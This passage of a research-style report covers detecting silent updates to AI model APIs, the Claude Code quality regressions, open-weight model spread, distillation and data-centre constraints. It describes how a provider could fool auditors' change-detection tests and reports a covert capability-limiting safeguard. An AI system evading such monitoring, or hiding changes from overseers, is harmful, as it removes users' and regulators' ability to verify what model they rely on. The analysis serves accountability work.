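S is the mean of 0.20 and 0.30, or 0.25. There are 20 ways to split six replies into two groups of three, and only the real grouping and the same grouping with the two groups swapped give an S of 0.25. The others give about 0.08. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, which is weak evidence despite the obvious gap. With ten replies a day there would be 184,756 groupings, and an equally clear gap would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

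Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. It could often detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, and it was more accurate than two older methods that would cost $146 and $332 a year. It was worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. In one model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. The largest of the five models had 8 billion weights, so these experiments are weaker evidence about leading models, which are far bigger.

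### Watching 189 endpoints

The researchers then applied the method to commercial endpoints. An endpoint is one named model that one provider offers through an API. They sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints at 10 providers over more than four months in 2025. They followed many endpoints for only part of that period, and the monitoring totaled 42.8 endpoint-years (one endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year).

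They compared each block of 24 hourly replies with the next and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the fragments' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The gap in the example above, 0.25, wouldn't have counted. This strict rule avoids false alarms but leaves out small changes and could miss a rollout spread over a week or more.

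Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. This is a little surprising, since anyone can check what such a model should do. Several companies can host the same model, though, and each chooses its own software, chips and numerical precision. Fireworks, one of these hosts, had about 2.2 changes per endpoint-year, compared with 0.4 for the developer xAI.

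Monitoring detected no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints over 6.9 endpoint-years. At the average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, there would have been about six, and the chance of seeing none would be around 0.3% (assuming that endpoints change independently, which isn't quite true). The data are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. They cover only models that return log probabilities, such as GPT-4.1 and a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. They exclude ChatGPT, where OpenAI released and then withdrew the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

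This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly every served model drifts. At 0.86 changes a year, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of changing within 90 days. For that chance to be 91%, the researchers would have had to miss more than nine in ten changes.

OpenAI's API has returned a label called system_fingerprint, meant to show which setup produced a reply. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports 69,600 observations of this label, collected for six model names over two months. It concludes that no name, not even a dated snapshot, was stable enough to identify one setup. A change in setup doesn't necessarily mean the model has changed, because a provider can move a model to different servers or software without noticeably changing its answers.

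Some other figures in this debate aren't evidence that a model was updated. *AgentProv* (2026) describes 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints as having "silently drifted", but the underlying test compared each endpoint with a reference copy of the model, not with its own past. A host that had served a compressed version from the first day would fail that test without having changed anything. Similarly, *KBF* (2026) found that 7 of 28 endpoints run by resellers didn't match the model they were supposed to offer, mostly when that model was an expensive version of Claude. These findings are good reasons to distrust some middlemen.

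The 37 suspected changes also remain unconfirmed. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier cases in June and July 2025. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method for detecting changes that needs only the text of a model's replies. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects to many providers, return log probabilities, and B3IT is meant for the rest.

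It relies on what they call border inputs, prompts for which two fragments are almost exactly tied as the likeliest next one. The reason these are useful has to do with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks. If the leading fragment's score is ahead of the runner-up's by d, and the temperature is T, the model picks the leader over the runner-up with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

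In an exact tie, d is 0 and each fragment comes up half the time at any temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the weights puts one fragment ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that fragment would come up 50.2% of the time, and nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it would come up 99.995% of the time, so a prompt that used to give two different answers would almost always give the same one.

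Most prompts are useless for detecting a small change to a model. If one fragment's score leads by 2 and the change makes that 2.01, the model gives the same answer before and after. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes if one fragment leads, and grows without limit for almost any change if two or more are tied. Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but rounding and random variation between requests make them fairly common in practice.

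To find border inputs, an auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose answers vary. The auditor then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check takes only three replies per input. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, three replies will all match a quarter of the time by chance, but this will happen on all five prompts only about one time in a thousand.

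The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts each, and on 76% with 2,000. Including models that answer only after some paid reasoning raised the share to 78%. These figures measure how widely the method can be used, not how often models change. The researchers chose endpoints costing at most $0.50 per million fragments on average, so the sample probably contains few leading models.

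In an earlier experiment, they looked for actual changes by checking 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. Eight endpoints changed, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. That is nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, perhaps because the rule for counting a change was different or because cheap hosts change more. Only one of the eight changes is directly confirmed. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI had announced this in its change log, but a customer who didn't read the log would have kept using the old name without knowing the model was different.

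### What an alarm doesn't tell you

Neither method can identify the cause of a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitoring system that raised an alarm in December 2025 about Parasail, a company that hosts models. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, but new model weights could have set off the same alarm.

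The methods also don't measure how much a change matters. S shows how far the probabilities of the first fragment after "x" have moved, not how well the model writes code. A switch to lower numerical precision could move many probabilities a little and be harmless, while a small amount of fine-tuning could make the model more willing to help with an attack. An alarm therefore can't show whether a model has become less safe, so somebody has to run the safety tests again. More thorough testing before the update wouldn't remove that need. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* includes a proof that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably establish whether it will still behave as intended after an update.

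A test that detects no change doesn't prove that a service is unchanged, because a provider can change how it treats only some requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that quietly weakened its answers to people working on cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and the prompt "x" would never have triggered it. Outsiders learned of it from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests and safeguards.

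After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible, like Fable 5's others. The company had at least disclosed what it was doing. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a provider could use the same technique without disclosing it, and aim it at one political group or even one person. It would be very hard for anyone else to find out.

A dishonest provider could also evade the tests by recognising the short, repetitive prompts that auditors send and answering them with the old model, or by switching models for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a host answered a fifth of requests with a compressed version of a model, a statistical comparison of the text did no better than chance. Chauvin and colleagues reply that others might discover inconsistencies caused by the evasion,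 and that this would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That is probably true of large companies, but less so of an obscure reseller.

### Three faults in Claude Code

Some of the most noticeable changes happen outside the model. In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the scaffolding around the model.

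| Introduced | Change | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to cut waiting times | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for over an hour, with a bug that kept clearing it on every later turn | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 April | New standing instruction to keep answers short | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

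Anthropic began investigating in early March but took until 20 April to resolve everything. Each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first the company couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

The bug was especially hard to find. It made Claude forget why it had done things, but only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce, one by hiding it in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

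The instruction to be brief limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction at once.

The API wasn't affected, so anyone running either detection method on it throughout those weeks should have correctly found no change. That result would not have helped people using Claude Code. As with GPT-4o, users noticed the change before any measurement showed it. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

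Providers can also miss problems in their own APIs. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs in 2025 that worsened Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. The account is Anthropic's own, but the company had little reason to invent such faults.

### Connecting a safety test to the model in use

Readers of a developer's safety report need to know whether the model tested is the one now answering requests. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, examines the public documentation of 13 providers, seven developers and six hosts. To fully connect the tested model to the served one, a provider had to name the exact version it had tested, show which version the API was serving, and explain when a change in behaviour would lead to new tests.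 None of the 13 did all three.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found much the same in a separate review of nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the developers publish numerical safety results, and all nine offer versioned model names in their APIs. But none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model behind a name is the one in the safety report.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't say which API version produced its results. Anthropic comes closest to identifying the version it tested, since its report on Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released version. Even so, some results are the worst case across several internal versions, and outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the API serves the final one. Outsiders know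 even less about chat apps, because none of the seven companies that run both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated version its chatbot is using.

Outsiders may also not be allowed to check for themselves. Six of the nine developers have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or contain broader bans on competitive use that could cover it. Cohere, which has the highest percentage score on Abraham and Bucknall's scale, explicitly prohibits benchmarking.

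These reviews cover only what companies publish. One person did the scoring for *Silent Updates*, although a co-author audited the evidence. A missing public link doesn't mean a company has swapped its model. The company may have good internal records, which a regulator with legal powers could ask to see.

### Possible remedies and their costs

Change logs are the easiest remedy, and eight of the nine developers already publish one. Most record launches and prices much more reliably than changes to existing models, and only two flag changes that affect safety. A complete log would also need to cover standing instructions, filters and the software that routes requests. Providers can log only the changes they know about, however. Anthropic told Claude Code users about the lower effort setting, but it couldn't tell them about a bug it hadn't noticed.

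Providers could also rely less on aliases. DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. Replicate, a hosting company, instead identifies each version by a hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the string. Old versions on Replicate remain available, so an auditor can return to the exact version they tested. Calculating a hash takes very little computation, but keeping many large models available ties up chips. Users also have to trust that the host is running the file the hash was calculated from.

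In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks more providers to return log probabilities, which would let anyone run the cheaper and more sensitive test. But log probabilities also reveal information about a secret model, and researchers have used them to work out parts of a closed model's design. Chauvin therefore makes the request mainly for open-weight models and those behind the leading edge, where copying is less of a worry.

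Cryptography offers much stronger assurance. With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that a specific model produced a specific answer without revealing the weights. According to Chauvin and colleagues, generating a proof for a model with 13 billion weights takes several minutes, which is far too slow for a chatbot. A method called TOPLOC needs much less computation but, like a zero-knowledge proof, requires the provider's cooperation.

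Secure hardware seems the most practical way to prove which model ran. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area that the provider's other software can't alter. The chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer. A user can then compare the signed fingerprint with the one published for the model that the developer tested.

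Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown using a model with 8 billion weights on a single chip. The chip produced about 3% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests, and about 15% less with one. The first fragment of each answer took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. A busy provider could probably accept that, although a leading model runs on many chips and the slowdown might be different.

The larger obstacle is getting providers to take part. They would have to install suitable chips, publish the measurements and use serving software that outsiders can inspect. Users would still have to trust the chip maker. Proof that the right weights were running would not have revealed any of the three faults in Claude Code.

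## How fast do openly released models spread, and what do people make of them?

Developers have very little control over how an open-weight model spreads and changes after they publish it. Other companies can be running it on their servers the same day, and within a week strangers may have made hundreds of modified versions.

### Kimi K3's release

According to the investor Tunguz, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only as a service on its own computers. Demand rose so quickly within 48 hours that the company stopped accepting new subscribers, as Leung reported in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026).

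Kimi K3's weights followed on 27 July. The 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Copying them takes about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, or 35 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits a second. When Willison wrote that day, OpenRouter already listed seven providers of K3, most charging the same as Moonshot. Any of them could later change its copy without telling customers, as some hosts of open models seem to have done.

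They could start so quickly partly because others had prepared. vLLM is free software for running models, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for K3 on the day the weights came out. Its developers had previewed their work a week earlier, so they must have known the design in advance.

The licence requires a company that sells access to models to have a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue, including that of its affiliates, passes $20 million in any 12 months. This restricts large cloud companies much more than anonymous users.

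Most people can't run a file of this size. The usual remedy is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. A weight stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 values, but one stored in 4 bits can take only 16, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available value. This shrinks the file to a quarter of its size and usually makes the answers a little worse. Quantization can't shrink K3 as much, because Moonshot's own files already use only about 4.5 bits per weight.

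Compressed copies of K3 therefore took longer to appear than hosted ones. Visitors to Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a page for such copies, complained that there were none, and somebody replied that the model was huge and asked for patience. The smallest copy mentioned there is 555 gigabytes, or about 1.6 bits per weight. One commenter ran K3 on a second-hand server with 128 gigabytes of memory by keeping the weights on ordinary drives and loading only the parts needed at each moment. This works because K3 uses only about 50 billion of its weights for each fragment of text. The server produced a little over one fragment a second, so a 1,000-fragment answer would take about 15 minutes.

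Smaller open models are much easier to run. According to Hugging Face, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, fits on a single H100 chip, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Anyone may download K3, but for now most of the organisations that can make full use of it have data centres.

### DeepSeek-R1's first two weeks

DeepSeek-R1 was released on 20 January 2025, and its early modifications are better documented than K3's. Hugging Face user fdaudens counted them after a week and again on 2 February.

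| Days after release | Downloads of DeepSeek's eight models | Modified versions by others | Downloads of modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 540,000 | More than 550 | 2.5 million |
| 13 | 2 million | More than 800 | More than 6 million |

According to one person's informal counts, about 80 new versions appeared per day in the first week, and people downloaded them several times as often as the originals. Most of the interest was in compressed copies that use less memory.

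The most popular modified version, with about a million downloads in that first week, combined the work of three parties. Alibaba had trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, DeepSeek had trained it further on R1's answers, and a user called bartowski had compressed the result. A fault in it could have come from any of the three.

### What people build, and on whose models

Hugging Face stores a short text record for every model, in which uploaders can name the model they started from. Researchers can use these records to build family trees of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed the records of about two million models. Uploaders write much of this information themselves, so the trees may miss links that they leave out.

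Models descended from Alibaba's Qwen family form the largest group. Hugging Face counted 151,448 of them in its August 2026 report, compared with 82,506 descended from Google's models, according to Constellation Research. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year. At that rate, at least a quarter of the total dates from 2026.

Most derivatives are small changes to somebody else's model. In *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset with slightly older totals, 70% of Qwen derivatives are adapters, 21% are fine-tuned models and 7% are compressed copies. An adapter is a small file of changes, usually made with LoRA, that doesn't work without the original weights. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, has nearly 39,000 derivatives from 17 models, 97% of them adapters.

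Few of these derivatives attract much notice. For *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2.67 million public models in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and at least 300 megabytes, only 7% had two or more likes. The number of derivatives is therefore decent evidence of how many people modify a model, but much weaker evidence that anyone relies on the results.

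Downloads are heavily concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined weekly Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. The 200 most downloaded models of each week came to 2,875 different models in total, about 0.15% of the collection, and accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

The leaders have changed, though. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, but their share has since fallen sharply. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community had the most downloads, with 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6%. The lmstudio-community account mainly repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, an app for running models on a personal computer. So although compressed copies are a small part of the family tree, they are often what people download.

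Two counts put China ahead of the United States in model downloads, but they disagree about the size of its lead. Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1% of downloads of those recent models to China and 15.8% to the United States, and most of the rest to individuals and online groups. Hugging Face's spring 2026 figures give China 41% and the United States 36.5% for the year to February 2026, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. Hugging Face's shares are presumably larger because it credits more repackaged copies to the original developer.

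### What a download count measures

A download count records how often people or programs downloaded a model's files from one website. It misses most use. A company that downloads K3 once and serves it to a million customers may add one to the count, while an automated test that downloads the same small model all day can add thousands.

Automated software tests can add to a model's download count. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, whose developers run automatic tests that can each download OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, found spikes of more than 10 million downloads for one small Qwen model.

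To correct for this, Longpre and colleagues count one download per user per day and leave out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many comparisons they also ignore downloads more than a year after a model's creation, because old software keeps fetching old models. These corrections greatly lower the count. They find roughly two billion downloads of all models over five years, whereas Hugging Face's public figures give Qwen alone 2.045 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Some of the difference must be real growth, but I doubt most of it is.

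Companies also choose the count that suits them. In August 2026, Alibaba announced 3 billion Qwen downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* pointed out that this was about one and a half times the downloads and twice the derivatives that Hugging Face had recorded. The download figures aren't strictly comparable, because Alibaba's covers other platforms, including its own ModelScope. Qwen still leads on Hugging Face alone, with nearly five times Google's 418 million downloads and nine times Meta's 227 million.

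### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions and fine-tunes the student on the answers. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning steps, the student can learn a method it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. A developer that also has the teacher's weights can train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), which contain far more information than the chosen token alone.

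This requires only a closed model's answers, which the provider sells, and not its weights. At K3's price of $15 per million fragments of output, 100,000 answers of 5,000 fragments each would cost $7,500. Some American models are roughly twice as expensive, so the same answers would cost about $15,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a main training run. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, everyone has access to some of the closed model's ability and can use the student as a teacher for other models.

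Providers can make distillation harder by forbidding it in their terms, blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. But they can't hide the answers, because those are what customers pay for. A small student model also usually can't match a much larger teacher in every area. Users have asked Moonshot for versions of K3 with 14 or 27 billion weights, and such a model would probably inherit some of K3's skills but far less of its knowledge.

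Outsiders can't easily tell how much of open models' progress comes from distilling closed ones. Published methods, people changing jobs and the developers' own research would all produce the same pattern of open models reaching a given score some months after closed ones.

### The lag behind closed models

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it takes the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index. It then finds the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that model, and counts the days since.

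The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples of its benchmark results, recalculates every model's score from each one, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older record holder in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag is four months under this generous test and six months if the open model's main score has to be strictly higher.

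Kimi K2.6 shows how the choice of test can change the measured lag. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above GPT-5 at 150.0 but below Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, which Google had released on 18 November 2025. On the strict test, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released. If it beat both Gemini 3 Pro and the next record holder, GPT-5.2 Pro at 154.2, in more than 5% of the samples, the lag would be only about eleven weeks, counted from 5 February, when GPT-5.3 Codex set a new record. That lag would grow by a day every day until a better open model appeared.

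Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8 (90% interval 7 to 11), similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the lag seems to have grown slightly.

Four months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so open models are further behind what OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly use internally, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

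Chatbot Arena scores models by having people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Tunguz interprets the scores as showing that closed models led by a very large margin in 2023, open models stayed close for nearly a year after R1, and closed models pulled ahead again with GPT-5.2 and Fable 5. That roughly fits the small increase in the lag estimated by Epoch AI, although votes measure what people like, which doesn't always match ability.

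The lag between closed and open models matters for oversight because it limits how long safeguards on a closed model can keep an ability from spreading. Anthropic withheld Mythos-level abilities from the public for almost three months while it built better safeguards. If the average lag applied to hacking skills, an open model with similar skills would have followed about a month after that. But the index averages many benchmarks, and the lag for any one skill could be much shorter or longer.

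### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can delete a model's download page, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Another Hugging Face account has uploaded the weight files of Moonshot AI's K3 along with *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, so deleting the original page would not remove the model even from Hugging Face.

A government could restrict a large model more easily than a small one, though. It could order hosting companies to drop K3, and most users would lose access because they can't run it themselves, although somebody with a copy could still take it to a host in another country. For a model that runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, there would be no short list of companies to order, because people could run it on their own computers.

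Corrections to an openly released model spread poorly because nobody has to install them, and models built from the old version keep its faults until their makers rebuild them. Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards, and the developer can't detect this when it happens on someone else's computer. European guidelines hold someone who modifies a model responsible as its provider only if the change is significant.

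### Arguments for and against publishing weights

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues against restricting open-weight models in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, from the point of view of countries that can't train their own. He cites research showing that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with AI chips, and that China and the United States together have 49 such regions, while the rest of the world has 52. Most governments must choose between running a smaller model themselves, which open weights make possible, and sending their data to a foreign company.

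The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so an obvious objection is that access is getting cheaper anyway. Gomes replies that this applies to running models that somebody else has trained. A country that buys cheap answers from abroad still depends on the company that sells them. The US government's order on Fable 5 illustrated this fairly well, since it cut off users everywhere for 19 days. Such an order could not have cut off users who already had a model on their own servers.

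The paradox in his title is that restriction may reduce safety. If governments limit open weights and offer no supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can audit them. His evidence is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These cases involve evasion of hardware controls and workplace rules, so neither shows what people would do if developers stopped publishing weights. Some people might settle for a worse model.

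Open weights also allow independent scrutiny. Researchers tried their log-probability test for silent changes on altered copies of open models, which they could not have made from a closed one. But outsiders can't tell from the weights what went into the training. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Without that data, outsiders can test a model but can't fully trace where its behaviour comes from.

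The main argument against publishing a model is that it can't be undone, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, after more testing. This makes waiting attractive whenever nobody is sure what a model can do, and more so as models become more capable. The argument is weaker when rivals are about to publish something similar. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights, three days after K3's launch, so if Moonshot had held K3 back, an open model of that size might still have appeared soon after.

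Governments also consider how open models affect their rivals. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, argues that open models help China put cheap AI into factories, logistics networks and robots, which then generate real-world data. According to TNW, Beijing has been considering curbs on foreign access to China's best models. These curbs would affect only future releases.

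Gomes proposes leaving the weights open and putting the controls in the chips. Chips would produce signed records of what they run, and those that didn't would be limited in how much computing they could do. He admits that older hardware is a problem. It seems to be a large one, because people already own millions of machines that can run a small model and will never produce such records. The idea suits a model like K3 much better, since almost everyone who runs it at a useful speed needs a data centre.

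## How far do chips and data centres limit the pace?

Anyone training a model the size of Kimi K3 needs a data centre, and so does almost everyone running one at a useful speed. A developer can copy the weights in minutes, but each new data centre needs its own building, chips and power supply. If the largest gains in ability come from adding more data centres, chips and power, AI can't progress much faster than the industries that supply them.

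### AI as heavy industry

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that a large AI data centre typically costs $44 billion for each gigawatt of power its servers can use, including $30 billion for computing equipment. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt for the most advanced sites, five to ten times the cost per gigawatt of a nuclear power plant.

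The largest data-centre companies plan to spend $715 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than the US energy sector invested in 2024. At Epoch AI's estimated price per gigawatt, the full sum would buy only about 16 gigawatts of server power, and some of it will go on other things. The IEA expects this spending to use up almost all the cash the biggest companies generate, so they increasingly have to borrow.

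Buyers also face a long wait for much of the equipment. The energy writer Mark Jaffe (2026) reported that the American manufacturer GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of gas turbines on order or reserved by mid-2026, with deliveries running into 2031. The company told investors that it would build turbines at a rate of 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). If output rises evenly between those dates, it will build about 113 gigawatts between July 2026 and the end of 2030, slightly less than the backlog, which explains why deliveries run into 2031. That schedule depends on the expansion succeeding. GE Vernova had shipped only 3 gigawatts in the previous quarter, and at that rate the backlog would last almost ten years.

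Siemens Energy's turbine production was "booked out" until its 2028 financial year, and its slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, according to S&P Global. Data centres account for only some of these orders, since electricity companies also want turbines for ordinary power stations.

The wait for a grid connection can be longer still, at five to ten years in many places. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects of all kinds are waiting in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026). The agency thinks reforms could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of them, so part of this wait comes from rules and procedures, as it did with aircraft certification.

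Chips have their own bottlenecks. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, and the most advanced factories depend on a single Dutch company for the lithography machines that print the circuits. In 2025 the industry was short of capacity for packaging, the final stage, in which the chip is enclosed and connected to power. Then high-end memory ran short. A leading AI system used less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will use more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Between late 2024 and early 2026, memory prices rose about tenfold, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'.

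The IEA reports that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Memory makers could build more factories, but they are cautious about adding much capacity, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp. Their caution is reasonable because a factory ordered now will take two years to open, and the market may have changed by then.

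| What a developer needs | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New chip factory | About 2 years | IEA |
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years | currentclimatedp |
| Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply | 2 to 3 years | IEA |
| Large gas turbines | About 5 years | IEA |
| Grid connection | As long as 5 to 10 years in many places | IEA |

Events unrelated to software can lengthen these waits. Chip factories need helium to cool their equipment, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 war in the Middle East damaged its plants. Chipmakers have since relied on stocks and other suppliers. Opposition from neighbours can also cause delays. In one quarter of 2025, 20 US data-centre projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed. Of the 21 large AI sites under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city with at least 100,000 residents,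 according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026).

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That figure assumes governments keep to their stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Reaching it from the 485 terawatt-hours given in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* would take growth of about 16% a year. In April the agency had also modelled a case in which demand for AI grows much faster. Electricity use in that case stayed fairly close to the central forecast until 2030, because the industry can't build quickly enough to meet the extra demand.

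Data centres' electricity use is the best argument that AI is tied to the pace of heavy industry. But its growth understates the growth in compute, because each generation of chips does more calculation per watt and the total includes data centres that do no AI work. In the IEA's April forecast, electricity use by AI-focused data centres more than triples by 2030, which means growth of at least 25% a year.

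### How builders get round the queues

The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so developers do not always have to wait for the slowest item in the table, which takes at least five years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a wider range for the sites Epoch AI tracks, from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

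These waits can overlap, because a company can order transformers and reserve turbines before it owns any land. Large companies also buy places in a queue years ahead, as with GE Vernova's reservations. A site can also generate its own power and skip the grid connection, at least at first. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of gas plants planned at US data centres. A later IEA figure, reported by currentclimatedp, is 70 gigawatts of on-site power of all kinds worldwide, of which only 5.6 gigawatts (8%) was under construction. The IEA is unenthusiastic about on-site power because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators and can run short of fuel.

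Epoch AI estimates these dates. It dates the start of construction from satellite images or permits, and assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet. An error of a few months wouldn't change the contrast with the 11 years an average large US weapons programme takes to reach first fielding, though it would matter more for predicting which company will have the most compute next spring.

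Growth can continue during a five-year wait for equipment because earlier orders keep arriving. The queues mainly prevent sudden changes of plan. A developer that discovers in December 2026 that it needs twice as much power as it expected can't get it by summer 2027 unless it rents from a company with spare capacity.

### Hyperion, from announcement to full power

Meta announced in December 2024 that it would build a very large data centre in rural Louisiana, which it later named Hyperion. It designed the site for 5 gigawatts.

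| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Meta announces the site |
| January 2028 | The first phase probably starts operating, on Epoch AI's estimate |
| By 2030 | Meta completes a first phase of 2 gigawatts |
| Unknown | The site reaches its full 5 gigawatts |

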